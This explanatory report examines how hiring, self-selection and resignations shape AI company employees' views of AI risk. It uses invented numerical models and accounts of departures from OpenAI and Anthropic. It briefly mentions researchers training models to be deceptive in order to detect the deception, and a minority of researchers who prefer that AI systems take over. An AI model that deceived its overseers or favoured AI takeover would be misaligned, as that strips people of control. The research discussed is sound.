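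In this model, each person's estimate equals the act's true value plus a random error. If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would go ahead with the act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20.

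Bostrom and colleagues discuss the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction. He at first resolved to tell no one, but changed his mind after war broke out because Germany was likely working on a bomb. His conversations with colleagues then started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project when he concluded that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed. The case for a careful AI company rests on a similar judgment about what rivals will do.

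Founding an AI company fits the model quite well, since a small group with enough money can do it without anyone else's agreement. The main complication is that in the model an act has the same value whoever performs it, while Anthropic's strategy assumes that it matters a great deal who leads in AI. Other researchers' reluctance to start such a company is weaker evidence against the founders' decision if the founders really were more careful than most.

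Joining is different because no single engineer can build a frontier model, so a company needs many people to say yes. But it doesn't need a majority of the field. It can hire the few thousand people who think best of it, while those who disagree work elsewhere. Candidates' errors also aren't independent, since they read the same essays and talk to one another. If everyone made the same error, 20 people would be no more likely to go wrong than one. And people who join for the money may not have judged the company favourably.

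Even where no one can act alone, if people decide using their own estimates, those who act will be the ones with favourable estimates, like the 30 engineers in the earlier example. With the same bell curve and a true value of −1, people whose estimates are above zero put the value at about +0.5 on average. If the true value is +1, the average among such people is about +1.3. They overestimate in both cases, but in the second they are right to act. So evidence that staff chose a company because they thought well of it doesn't show that the company does harm.

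The same process could make the staff of every AI company think theirs is the responsible one. A commenter on the forum essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* worried that people at many companies believe their own would use power better than whichever company replaced it. If candidates compare several equally responsible companies, make some errors in judging them and pick the one that looks best, each company will end up with staff who overrate it.

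Candidates can correct for this. Bostrom and colleagues advise each person to ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of their model, where the value of acts varies as much as people's errors do, each of two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Too much caution can also do harm, because a good project may need someone willing to go against the majority. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against such caution and complains that people often invoke the curse to stop others from acting.

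### Six candidates

Job candidates make at least two judgments, one about the risk from AI and one about the employer's effect on that risk. In this invented example, a candidate's general risk estimate, *R*, is either 1% or 20%. The candidate also believes the employer reduces that risk by a fraction *d*, which is −0.2, 0 or +0.2. A negative value means the employer increases the risk. All six combinations are equally common, so candidates' risk estimates are unrelated to their opinions of the employer.

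A candidate joins if 1 + 50 × *R* × *d* is above zero. The 1 is the job's personal appeal, including pay and interesting work. *R* × *d* is how much the candidate thinks the company lowers the chance of catastrophe, and the 50 is how much the candidate cares about lowering it. With these numbers, candidates decline if they think the company raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points or more.

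| *R* | *d* | Believed effect on risk | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.2 | up 0.2 points | 0.9 | joins |
| 1% | 0 | none | 1.0 | joins |
| 1% | +0.2 | down 0.2 points | 1.1 | joins |
| 20% | −0.2 | up 4 points | −1.0 | declines |
| 20% | 0 | none | 1.0 | joins |
| 20% | +0.2 | down 4 points | 3.0 | joins |

Only the worried candidate who thinks the company is harmful declines the job. An unworried candidate may think just as badly of the company but still joins, because a fifth of a small risk isn't worth giving up a good job for. Among the five who join, mean *R* falls from 10.5% to 8.6% and mean *d* rises from 0 to 0.04. The staff are slightly less worried than the candidates as a whole and think slightly better of the company.

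Now suppose the company wants people who take the danger seriously and hires only those with an *R* of 20%. Two of the five remain, with a mean *d* of 0.1. They are much more worried about AI than the six original candidates were on average, and they also think much better of the company, although nobody changed their mind or reasoned badly. A journalist would be wrong to take their worry as a sign of independence from the company, because the worried people who disapproved of it never joined.

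Selection also creates a link between the two beliefs. Among the five who would join, those with an *R* of 1% have a mean *d* of 0, while those with an *R* of 20% have a mean *d* of 0.1. In a survey of a company that hired all five, the most worried staff would be the most favourable to their employer. There was no such link among the original candidates, so this result would not show that understanding the danger leads people to appreciate the company's strategy.

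### Changing the pay or the hiring screen

These results depend on the job's personal appeal, which was 1 in the example and varies in the table. A negative figure means that taking the job is a sacrifice, perhaps because the candidate has a much better offer elsewhere.

| Personal appeal | Who is willing to join | Mean *R* | Mean *d* | Mean *d* if the company hires only people with *R* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
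| 3 | all six | 10.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | all but the worried critic | 8.6% | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | everyone who doesn't think the company harmful | 10.5% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | the two who think the company helps | 10.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | only the worried supporter | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the job is a real sacrifice, only someone who is both very worried and convinced that the company helps will take it, so the company gets a committed staff without having to screen for commitment. When the job is attractive enough, all six want it and self-selection disappears, as in Prendergast's model at high wages. A company that paid well and hired only worried people would have a staff with a mean *R* of 20% whose opinion of their employer was no better than outsiders'.

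The makeup of the staff also depends on what the company screens for. If the company asked candidates whether they believed in its mission and took only those with a *d* of +0.2, mean *d* would be 0.2 but mean *R* would stay at 10.5%. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a screen that selects against worry, at a company that must either take a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose a fifth of its market share. If it hires only people who mistakenly think the danger is small, its staff will sincerely approve of taking the risk. In the six-candidate example, with appeal back at 1, hiring only people with an *R* of 1% gives a staff who are hardly worried and whose mean *d* is 0.

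The formula leaves out people who join a company to change it from within. It counts joining as endorsing everything the company does, even though one more engineer has only a small effect on what the company does. If the worried critic expected to do more good inside the company than outside it, all six candidates would join even at an appeal of 1.

Pay at Anthropic has risen greatly since 2021, so its early staff may resemble the lower rows of the table, while its recent hires may resemble the upper ones. If so, the average employee's opinion of the company could become less favourable as the company grows richer, even if no individual's opinion changes.

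## How do hiring and resignations sort staff by their views?

Views about AI can affect who applies to an AI company, who passes the interviews, who accepts an offer and who stays. Most of the evidence comes from a few insiders and a handful of famous resignations, so it shows more about how this sorting works than about how strong it is.

### Who applies

AI companies advertise their purpose along with their jobs. Anthropic has asked candidates on its application form why they want to work there and told them that it values the answer highly. OpenAI describes itself in job advertisements as dedicated to making general-purpose AI benefit all of humanity, and Google DeepMind calls safety and ethics its highest priority in its own advertisements. Such language probably does little to sort candidates by their views, because the companies sound alike and hardly anyone objects to benefiting humanity.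 An essay question may do more, but candidates who want the job can quickly learn what Anthropic believes from its website and tailor their answers.

Outside groups also advise people who already worry about AI on where to work. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, has long encouraged readers to consider working on AI safety, including at AI companies. In July 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, a forum user urged the charity to remove the company from its job board. The charity had already limited its OpenAI listings to jobs in safety and information security, and it kept those. Advice like this can move worried candidates from one company to another without changing how many of them join the industry. It probably affected small safety teams more than the thousands of engineers and sales staff who have joined these companies since.

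Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that "selective hiring is very real" and that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company. In the comments under Vojta Kovarik's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, he says that those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave largely for that reason. He guesses that the vast majority of his colleagues don't take the risk of extinction seriously, and that most don't really take seriously the prospect of AI that matches humans across the board.

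Gao offered all this as a guess, and someone who often thinks about extinction may find ordinary colleagues complacent. But he works at OpenAI, and Coxon, who spent most of three years there, also wrote that many of its staff had not absorbed what was at stake.

### Selection that nobody intends

Gao described people who turn OpenAI down. Kovarik's essay is more about companies choosing people whose beliefs suit them, which he argues can happen without anyone planning it. Companies compete, and the successful ones tend to have habits that help them make money, whether or not anyone understands why they work. A manager who hires for "culture fit" may end up with a team that sees little danger in the product or seldom speaks up.

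The sorting can continue after hiring. In Kovarik's account, a company may give the people who recognise a risk too little money, or develop a culture that leads them to leave, without having to fire them. Gao's description of promotion at OpenAI partly fits this account. People there get ahead by doing things that are obviously useful to the company, so alignment work does much better if it also improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher who mainly worries about a system that doesn't exist yet will find it harder to do such work. But Gao doubted another of Kovarik's mechanisms, in which a company keeps its teams apart so that nobody can understand the whole risk.

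Kovarik said these are possibilities. He didn't know how much each one matters, or even whether their overall effect makes companies less responsible.

Kovarik himself pointed out that his argument is also hard to refute. If interview records showed no preference for unworried candidates, a critic could reply that the preference was hidden in the scores for culture fit. If those scores showed no preference either, the critic could suggest a subtler form of bias. Kovarik compared this to research on unfair discrimination, where real bias is often indirect but a determined investigator can always propose another hidden cause.

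Testing Kovarik's argument requires saying in advance what would count against it. One commenter suggested some useful questions, such as whether interviews touch on how concerned an applicant is about the danger of AI, and how many employees who voice a serious disagreement are still at the company two years later. If equally skilled candidates got offers at the same rate whatever they thought of the danger, and dissenters stayed as long as everyone else, the argument would mostly fail. The companies could check this in their own records.

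The scarcity of top AI researchers gives some reason to doubt that companies screen them hard for convenient beliefs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that desperate for talent will tolerate awkward opinions. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

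### What rapid growth does

Gao thinks it is almost impossible to keep a shared outlook in a company growing as fast as OpenAI, which he says roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. Beyond about ten people, he says, keeping a culture takes constant effort, and recruiting becomes much harder if everyone has to agree. New staff bring habits from their old employers and gather in what he calls "googletowns and amazontowns". Most of them, like most people anywhere, see their work as just a job and have no strong beliefs about where the technology is going.

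In a fast-growing company, the views of recruits affect the average much more than the views of leavers do, unless the leavers are very unusual. If a company of 1,000 doubles while losing a tenth of its people, it makes 1,100 hires and has 100 departures. In a company that doubles every year and loses nobody, half the staff have been there for less than a year and only an eighth for more than three. Rapid growth is therefore a problem for Schneider's theory, which assumes that new people keep resembling the old ones.

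Another commenter found this explanation inadequate, arguing that OpenAI hadn't started out as an ordinary company, and that if worried people refuse to join and those inside feel sidelined, it has in effect filtered them out. Both explanations could be right. Growth alone could only pull the average view at OpenAI towards that of ordinary software engineers, while filtering could make its staff less worried than engineers elsewhere.

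Anthropic has grown quickly too, but its culture seems to have held up better. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them, Coxon, said that Anthropic's staff, who call themselves "ants", debate in long written essays and will switch at short notice to duller, lower-status work if the mission needs it. He was there for only four months, though, and worked in research, where mission commitment is probably stronger than in sales.

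### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

The clearest case of worried staff leaving in large numbers is OpenAI in 2024. In May, co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever resigned, along with Jan Leike. The two had led the "superalignment" team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

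Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, also left in 2024. That August he told Fortune that the number of people there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. This is the best figure available, but it is an estimate by a critic who had already left, and it depends on whom he counted as a safety researcher. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, left later that year and then founded AVERI, an organisation for independently auditing AI companies.

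Kokotajlo had first tried to change OpenAI from within. He told New York Magazine that its leaders were very good at listening carefully, agreeing and then doing nothing. His account fits Gao's view that most of the worried people who left OpenAI left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Gao could think of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had arguably lost his job for acting on a fear of extinction, and called the circumstances "pretty complicated".

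OpenAI fired three more employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent. But companies have ordinary reasons to fire people who leak, and Curi's report does not establish that the three lost their jobs for their views on AI risk.

According to 不懂经, the former employees in the New York Magazine interviews had known about the dangers of AI from the start, and some had joined because of them. Their trust in the companies and the people running them later changed. This means their comparative estimates had changed, but their general risk estimates may not have.

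### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon is the best-documented example. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of text. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. He announced his resignation on 8 September, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

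In his post, he said he thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes far better than OpenAI's. Jeff Wu drew a similar contrast in the New York Magazine interviews. Wu spent six years at OpenAI, some of them on the superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He remembered that OpenAI dwelt on the benefits of AI and felt some need to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic talked more about danger and justified its own speed by pointing to its rivals' irresponsibility.

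The matching accounts from Coxon and Wu are probably the best evidence that general risk estimates are higher at Anthropic than at OpenAI, since few people have seen both companies from the inside and are free to talk about it. But Coxon and Wu gave up on both companies, and someone who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and been happy there might describe the difference differently.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He decided to leave after a conversation with the company's head of research about plans for the coming year. Some of those involved, he recalled, no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. The Next Web's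 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry.

Several colleagues, including Hubinger and Marks, agreed with him in public and stayed. Lichtenberg reports that another, the safety researcher Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate".

Nolan wrote that Coxon called on other employees to follow his lead, but Coxon didn't ask anyone to resign in the full post, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He urged researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like" and asked whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which an employee could do without leaving.

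If the people most troubled by his post stay and argue rather than resign, the company keeps them and may even change course. Worried staff also have less reason to leave if they think they are having an effect. Curi reports that researchers at OpenAI had openly criticised a pro-AI political group before the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Employees also say they helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers on regulation, though a spokesperson said that OpenAI bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology.

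### Other departures and retention

In February 2026, seven months before Coxon's post, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) described a wave of researchers and executives who issued warnings as they left, but their concerns differed. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week as Sharma over its plans for advertising and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. A person could share all of these concerns without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

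In October, David Robinson objected to how OpenAI runs itself. He had spent three and a half years there, led the writing of its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought too careless for what its models could now do. He wanted layers of backup like those in a nuclear power plant, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers. Robinson's departure bears mainly on own-model estimates. He helped produce the documents in which OpenAI states how risky its models are, and he left because he thought the company wasn't careful enough with those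 models.

Few figures cover all departures, including those that drew no public attention. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept about 80% of its recruits for two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is consistent with a shared mission keeping people in their jobs. But Google DeepMind did almost as well, and a fast-rising share price also makes people stay. Measuring how far attrition changes a company's views would require separate retention rates for worried and unworried staff, which nobody has published.

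### How departures change the average

In a hypothetical company of 100 employees, ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, 30 put it at 20% and 60 put it at 5%, so the average estimate is 14%. If the ten most worried employees resign, the average among the remaining 90 is 10%, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new. If the company then replaces the ten with people who think like the other 90, the average stays at 10%.

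An outsider who saw only the two averages might think staff had found the latest models reassuring. The median would not show the change, since it was 5% both before and after.

In a big company the overall effect will usually be small, because few people leave over safety, but the effect on a small team can be large. Imagine a company of 1,500 people with an average estimate of 14%. Its safety team has 30 members, 14 of whom say 50% and 16 of whom say 20%. If the 14 leave, the company's average falls only to 13.7%, but the safety team's falls from 34% to 20%. The proportions roughly match Kokotajlo's count for OpenAI, but the estimates are made up. Safety teams run the tests and draft the risk reports, so a loss that barely shows in a staff survey could noticeably change what the company publishes.

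All this assumes that the people who leave are the ones with the highest general risk estimates. Coxon's case suggests that their opinion of the company's strategy may matter more. He thought badly of Anthropic's strategy but seems to agree with Hubinger about the danger, and his departure probably did little to change the average general risk estimate among Anthropic's staff.

Resignations by staff who think their employer increases AI risk may not show up in a survey about that risk. Suppose 100 employees all put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Eighty think their employer lowers it by one percentage point and 20 think their employer raises it by two, so on average they think the company lowers it by 0.4 points. If the 20 critics leave, the remaining staff still put the risk at 20%, but the average reduction they credit to the company is now a full point, even though nobody has changed their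 mind. At a safety-focused company, where nearly everyone is worried about AI to begin with, this effect is probably more important than sorting by level of worry.

Attrition can also remove people who aren't worried about AI. Gao guesses that very able staff who care mainly about money leave after a few years to retire or start their own companies. If they are less worried than their colleagues, their departure makes the remaining staff more worried on average. The same could happen at Anthropic, where many employees hold very valuable shares.

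### When the leavers join a rival

People who leave one AI company often join another. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and Wu made the same move that year. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to go from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, though OpenAI also had more engineers.

When very worried employees change companies, they lower the average estimate of risk at the company they leave and raise it at the one they join. Suppose company O has five employees who put the risk at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 60%, and company A has three who put it at 30%, 40% and 50%. If the person at 60% moves from O to A, the average at O drops from 18% to 7.5% and the average at A rises from 40% to 45%. The gap between the companies grows from 22 to 37.5 percentage points, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

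A less worried mover can lower the average at both companies. If the mover's figure is 20% instead of 60%, O starts with an average of 10%. The move then lowers O's average to 7.5% and A's from 40% to 35%. The mover was more worried than most people at O and less worried than everyone at A. A journalist comparing surveys from before and after would find concern falling at both companies and might well report that the industry was becoming less worried, even though no one had changed their view.

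Coxon may have been this second kind of mover when he joined Anthropic. He recalled that the work at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he was content to leave the big strategic questions to others. He grew more afraid as he saw what the next models might be able to do.

People who leave the industry are no longer counted in staff surveys, but some join the groups that outsiders compare staff with. Brundage, for example, now works on auditing AI companies. If enough worried former employees join auditors, universities and campaign groups, outside experts as a group become more worried while staff become less worried, which widens the gap between them.

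### Why famous resignations are a biased sample

The public hears about very few departures. If Anthropic still loses roughly 10% of its staff a year, as SignalFire's figure implies, several hundred people leave annually. Sharma and Coxon are two of them. The rest presumably left for the usual reasons, such as a better offer, a new baby, a bad manager or an idea for a start-up. Someone who quits because colleagues are too gloomy about AI is unlikely to post about it, and newspapers would be unlikely to cover it.

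The attention a resignation gets doesn't track the person's seniority or expertise. Lichtenberg compared the audiences for three resignation posts. Leike's drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million in its first two days, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Sharma had run a safety team at the same company seven months earlier. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime, and to people's tendency to believe claims they hear repeatedly. The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or that more people were leaving.

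A sample of public resignation letters probably also misses some worried people. When Kokotajlo resigned in 2024, OpenAI tied keeping shares he had already earned to a promise not to criticise the company. He refused to sign and eventually kept the shares. Others in his position may have signed and said nothing. Someone who hopes to work at another AI company also has good reason to leave without public criticism, whatever they think of the danger. Counting resignation letters therefore can't settle whether leavers are more worried than stayers. A company could find out by asking everyone who leaves and everyone who stays the same questions about risk.

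## Why do people who fear catastrophe from AI work at the companies building it?

Most worried staff start from the belief that someone will build powerful AI whether or not they help. They add that a careful company in the lead can influence rivals and governments, that safety researchers need access to the strongest models, or that a worried person can do more good inside a company than outside. People can accept some of these reasons and reject others. For example, someone might think Anthropic makes the world more dangerous and still want its alignment team to be as good as possible.

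### The case for a careful company

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, defended working there in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July of that year. He said too many people in the industry don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so he rejected the common view that AI companies all wish they could slow down and are only waiting for one another. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would like it to slow, but thought the world would be worse off on balance if they stayed away.

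Nobody has a good way to check a judgement like that. Karnofsky also has an unusually large stake in it because his wife is Anthropic's president, as he pointed out before making his case. His marriage was part of his reason for joining the company. He said that non-profits can offer neutrality, but that nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked.

Karnofsky thinks a company with leading models can invent safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, and can tell the world how such models behave. It can also win recruits by acting responsibly, which pushes competitors to do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this competition a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always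 take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less sure that what candidates say is reliable, because those who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it wants to hear.

Karnofsky compares this to campaigns for farm animals. Campaigners won cage-free egg promises from companies far more easily than they won new laws, but this worked only because the change was cheap. He admits that cheap precautions won't be enough for AI, and he sees no way to make the risk really low unless governments set rules for everyone. So his argument supports a careful company as a way to make things somewhat better while people wait for regulation. That wait could be long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to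 say hello.

Anthropic's 2023 argument about access to models has grown stronger in one way. Karnofsky says that safety researchers used to do mostly theoretical work with little feedback, whereas now they can train a model to be deceptive, try to detect the deception and see whether they succeeded. But access no longer always requires a job at the company. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees. If other companies follow, a worried researcher will be able to study the strongest models without helping to build or sell them.

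### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is the most thorough account of one person's choice. Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team studying the risks and effects of advanced AI, and left in 2025 to help write Anthropic's instructions for how Claude should behave. He gives a "double-digit" probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this or play an important part in it.

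Carlsmith doesn't believe any company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The best plan he can see relies either on luck or on AI systems working out how to make superintelligence safe. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the present danger. He thinks the only good reason to try to build it is that someone else may do so anyway. He would prefer enforceable rules that stop everyone until people understand much better how to build it safely.

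He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident of this. He also expected to learn a lot, having written about AI companies for years from a distance. He judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It is well placed to study leading models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, and he thought this outweighed its contribution to the race. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that this test leaves out what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, which might also be useful.

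Carlsmith was "less sure than I'd like to be" that Anthropic does more good than harm, but didn't think his decision depended on it. To a first approximation, he says, a new employee strengthens whatever an institution is already doing. But some people's work can push the other way, and he thinks, for example, that Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, are right to be there. An alignment researcher can use this argument much more easily than someone who sells Claude or makes it more capable.

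He raises an objection to his own job, which is that better instructions won't help much if most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He accepts that this has some merit. But he thinks a system could also do terrible harm by following flawed instructions, and that he is especially well suited to this kind of work.

He took several precautions against losing his independence. He had published his main views before he joined. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. He accepted that the job might still change what he believed or was willing to say.

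A reader commented that the essay seemed to be a complete justification for *not* working at Anthropic and that Carlsmith should promote an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the arguments differently. Readers can't judge between these views from the essay, because Carlsmith chose not to explain how he compared the job with his other options. Taking the job is still consistent with his fears about AI, since he thinks his work there may lower the risk.

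Carlsmith may not be typical. Before he started, he had the impression that he worried substantially more about misaligned AI than the median person at Anthropic, leaders included. But at least one senior colleague sounds much like him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

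### Optimism, fatalism and money

Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies Silicon Valley culture, has heard a wider range of motives. She told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she had asked researchers at frontier AI companies why they were building AI, in hour-long, off-the-record conversations. Almost all of them expected it to displace many workers within a few years, and she said it wasn't uncommon for such researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%.

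The most common answer was probably optimism. Many researchers told her that if AI goes well, it will cure all diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from unpleasant work, and they were willing to accept some danger for those benefits. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks the danger outweighs the benefits for now, so his case depends on what rivals will do. An optimist could want to build AI even without rivals, and might stay at a company without believing that it reduces risk.

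She also found a widespread belief that nobody can stop the technology, which researchers summed up as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." On its own, this is a poor reason to join. If AI will arrive at the same time and in the same form whatever anyone does, an engineer who helps build it does neither harm nor good. To have a positive reason to join, the engineer must also believe that people can choose how AI is built, even though they can't stop it from being built. Amodei argues this explicitly in his second essay, where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

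Some researchers also wanted a financial stake in the future. Sun has met many young workers who sought jobs at AI companies because they feared joining a "permanent underclass" once machines do most work. A friend told her that about half of her group of Berkeley PhD students had decided to finish early to take such jobs. Believing in rapid progress gives such people a reason to join even if they are not committed to the mission.

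A much smaller group told Sun that they didn't mind whether humans stay in control, or even preferred that AI systems take over. She didn't think this view was common inside the companies, but some of the people who held it were influential. Surveying people only on how likely humans are to lose control would not reveal how differently they feel about that prospect.

Sun's interviewees included friends and acquaintances, and she gave no count of how many people held each view. Her account is good evidence that these motives exist, but not of how common they are at any one company.

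### An invented calculation

An example with invented numbers shows what a worried person has to believe for the main argument to work. Suppose that one company will build the AI system that determines whether things go well or badly. Without the safety-focused company, a rival builds the system and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If the safety-focused company takes part, it has a 25% chance of building the system, with a risk of 10%. Otherwise a rival builds it, with a risk of 15%. The total risk is then a quarter of 10% plus three quarters of 15%, or 13.75%, which is lower than the 15% risk without the company.

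Now suppose the company's participation speeds up the race and adds two percentage points to the risk. The total becomes 15.75%, and the world would be safer without it. But if staff believe their company would build the system at a risk of 6% instead of 10%, they calculate a total of 14.75%, and joining looks right again.

| Assumption | Risk if the company builds it | Risk if a rival builds it | Added by a faster race | Total |
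|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety-focused company | none | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| The company takes part | 10% | 15% | 0 | 13.75% |
| It also speeds up the race | 10% | 15% | 2 points | 15.75% |
| Staff trust their company more | 6% | 15% | 2 points | 14.75% |
| Rivals copy some of its methods | 10% | 13% | 2 points | 14.25% |

With these numbers, the company reduces the total risk only if its own risk is below 7%. A loyal employee who puts that figure at 6% and a critic who puts it at 10% could agree about everything else and still reach opposite conclusions about joining. In a survey of general risk estimates, they would give similar answers, 14.75% and 15.75%. The case for the mission depends on how the total risk with the company compares to the total without it, and here staff's estimate of that difference depends on how much they trust their employer.

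The last row of the table shows why the race to the top is so important to the argument. A rival builds the decisive system three times out of four, so cutting rivals' risk by one point does three times as much good as cutting the company's own by the same amount. If other companies copied none of its methods, the company would have to be much safer than they are, or much more likely to finish first, to make up for speeding up the race.

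The baseline of 15% might also be too high. If the company didn't exist, some of its safety researchers might work for its rivals and bring the risk from those rivals down to 14%. In that case even the loyal employee's total of 14.75% would be too high to justify the company.

An individual's choice is a different question, as Carlsmith says. Even if the critic is right that the company raises total risk by 0.75 percentage points, a safety researcher who reduces the company's own risk from 10% to 9.9% still lowers the total by 0.025 points. That is small, but it would be a lot for one person to achieve.

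### Does the company speed up the race?

Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also thinks a leading company has more influence over others, and that Anthropic therefore has to balance the two effects. Mowshowitz objects that competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its good practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate. Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead.

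Karnofsky replies that the race would be nearly as fast without people like him. But how much a slight change of speed matters depends on how valuable the extra time would be. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that another year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. If so, making AI arrive even a few months sooner might be harmful, which should especially worry employees who value a slowdown.

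Amodei has a partial answer. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are an "almost endless gold mine" for such research. If he is right, the valuable time for this research is the period between the first useful models and the first critically dangerous ones. A company that brought both forward by a year would not change the length of that period. But legislators would still have a year less to prepare, and the argument doesn't justify speeding up development now.

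Karnofsky's picture of eager rivals may also be out of date. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for slower progress. Praising a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, so this isn't strong evidence that they would do it. But it makes the industry look more like a group of companies waiting for one another to slow down than Karnofsky thought a year earlier.

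### Will the company stay careful?

The 10% in the calculation is for a system that doesn't exist yet, and the company may have changed a great deal by the time it builds one. If competition lowered Anthropic's standards until its own risk was 13%, the total would rise to 16.5%, and the people who joined because of those standards would be helping to increase the danger. Coxon left partly because he expected something like this.

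Carlsmith reviews the evidence that Anthropic's commitments have already weakened. Anthropic now advances the frontier of AI capabilities, though some early investors seem to have got the impression that it had committed not to. Critics say it weakened parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example by narrowing its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to a model. Anthropic also used secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it, but has since dropped them.

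Carlsmith thinks the secret agreements were bad but is more forgiving of Anthropic for pushing the frontier. He says the company once took costly steps to avoid doing so, which suggests that its reluctance was genuine. In his view, giving up that reluctance isn't the same as breaking a promise. He hadn't studied the policy changes closely and thought they might have been reasonable, but he still took them as a sign of how little voluntary policies can guarantee. He is also wary of any argument for Anthropic that relies on the company doing good even when that would cripple its business.

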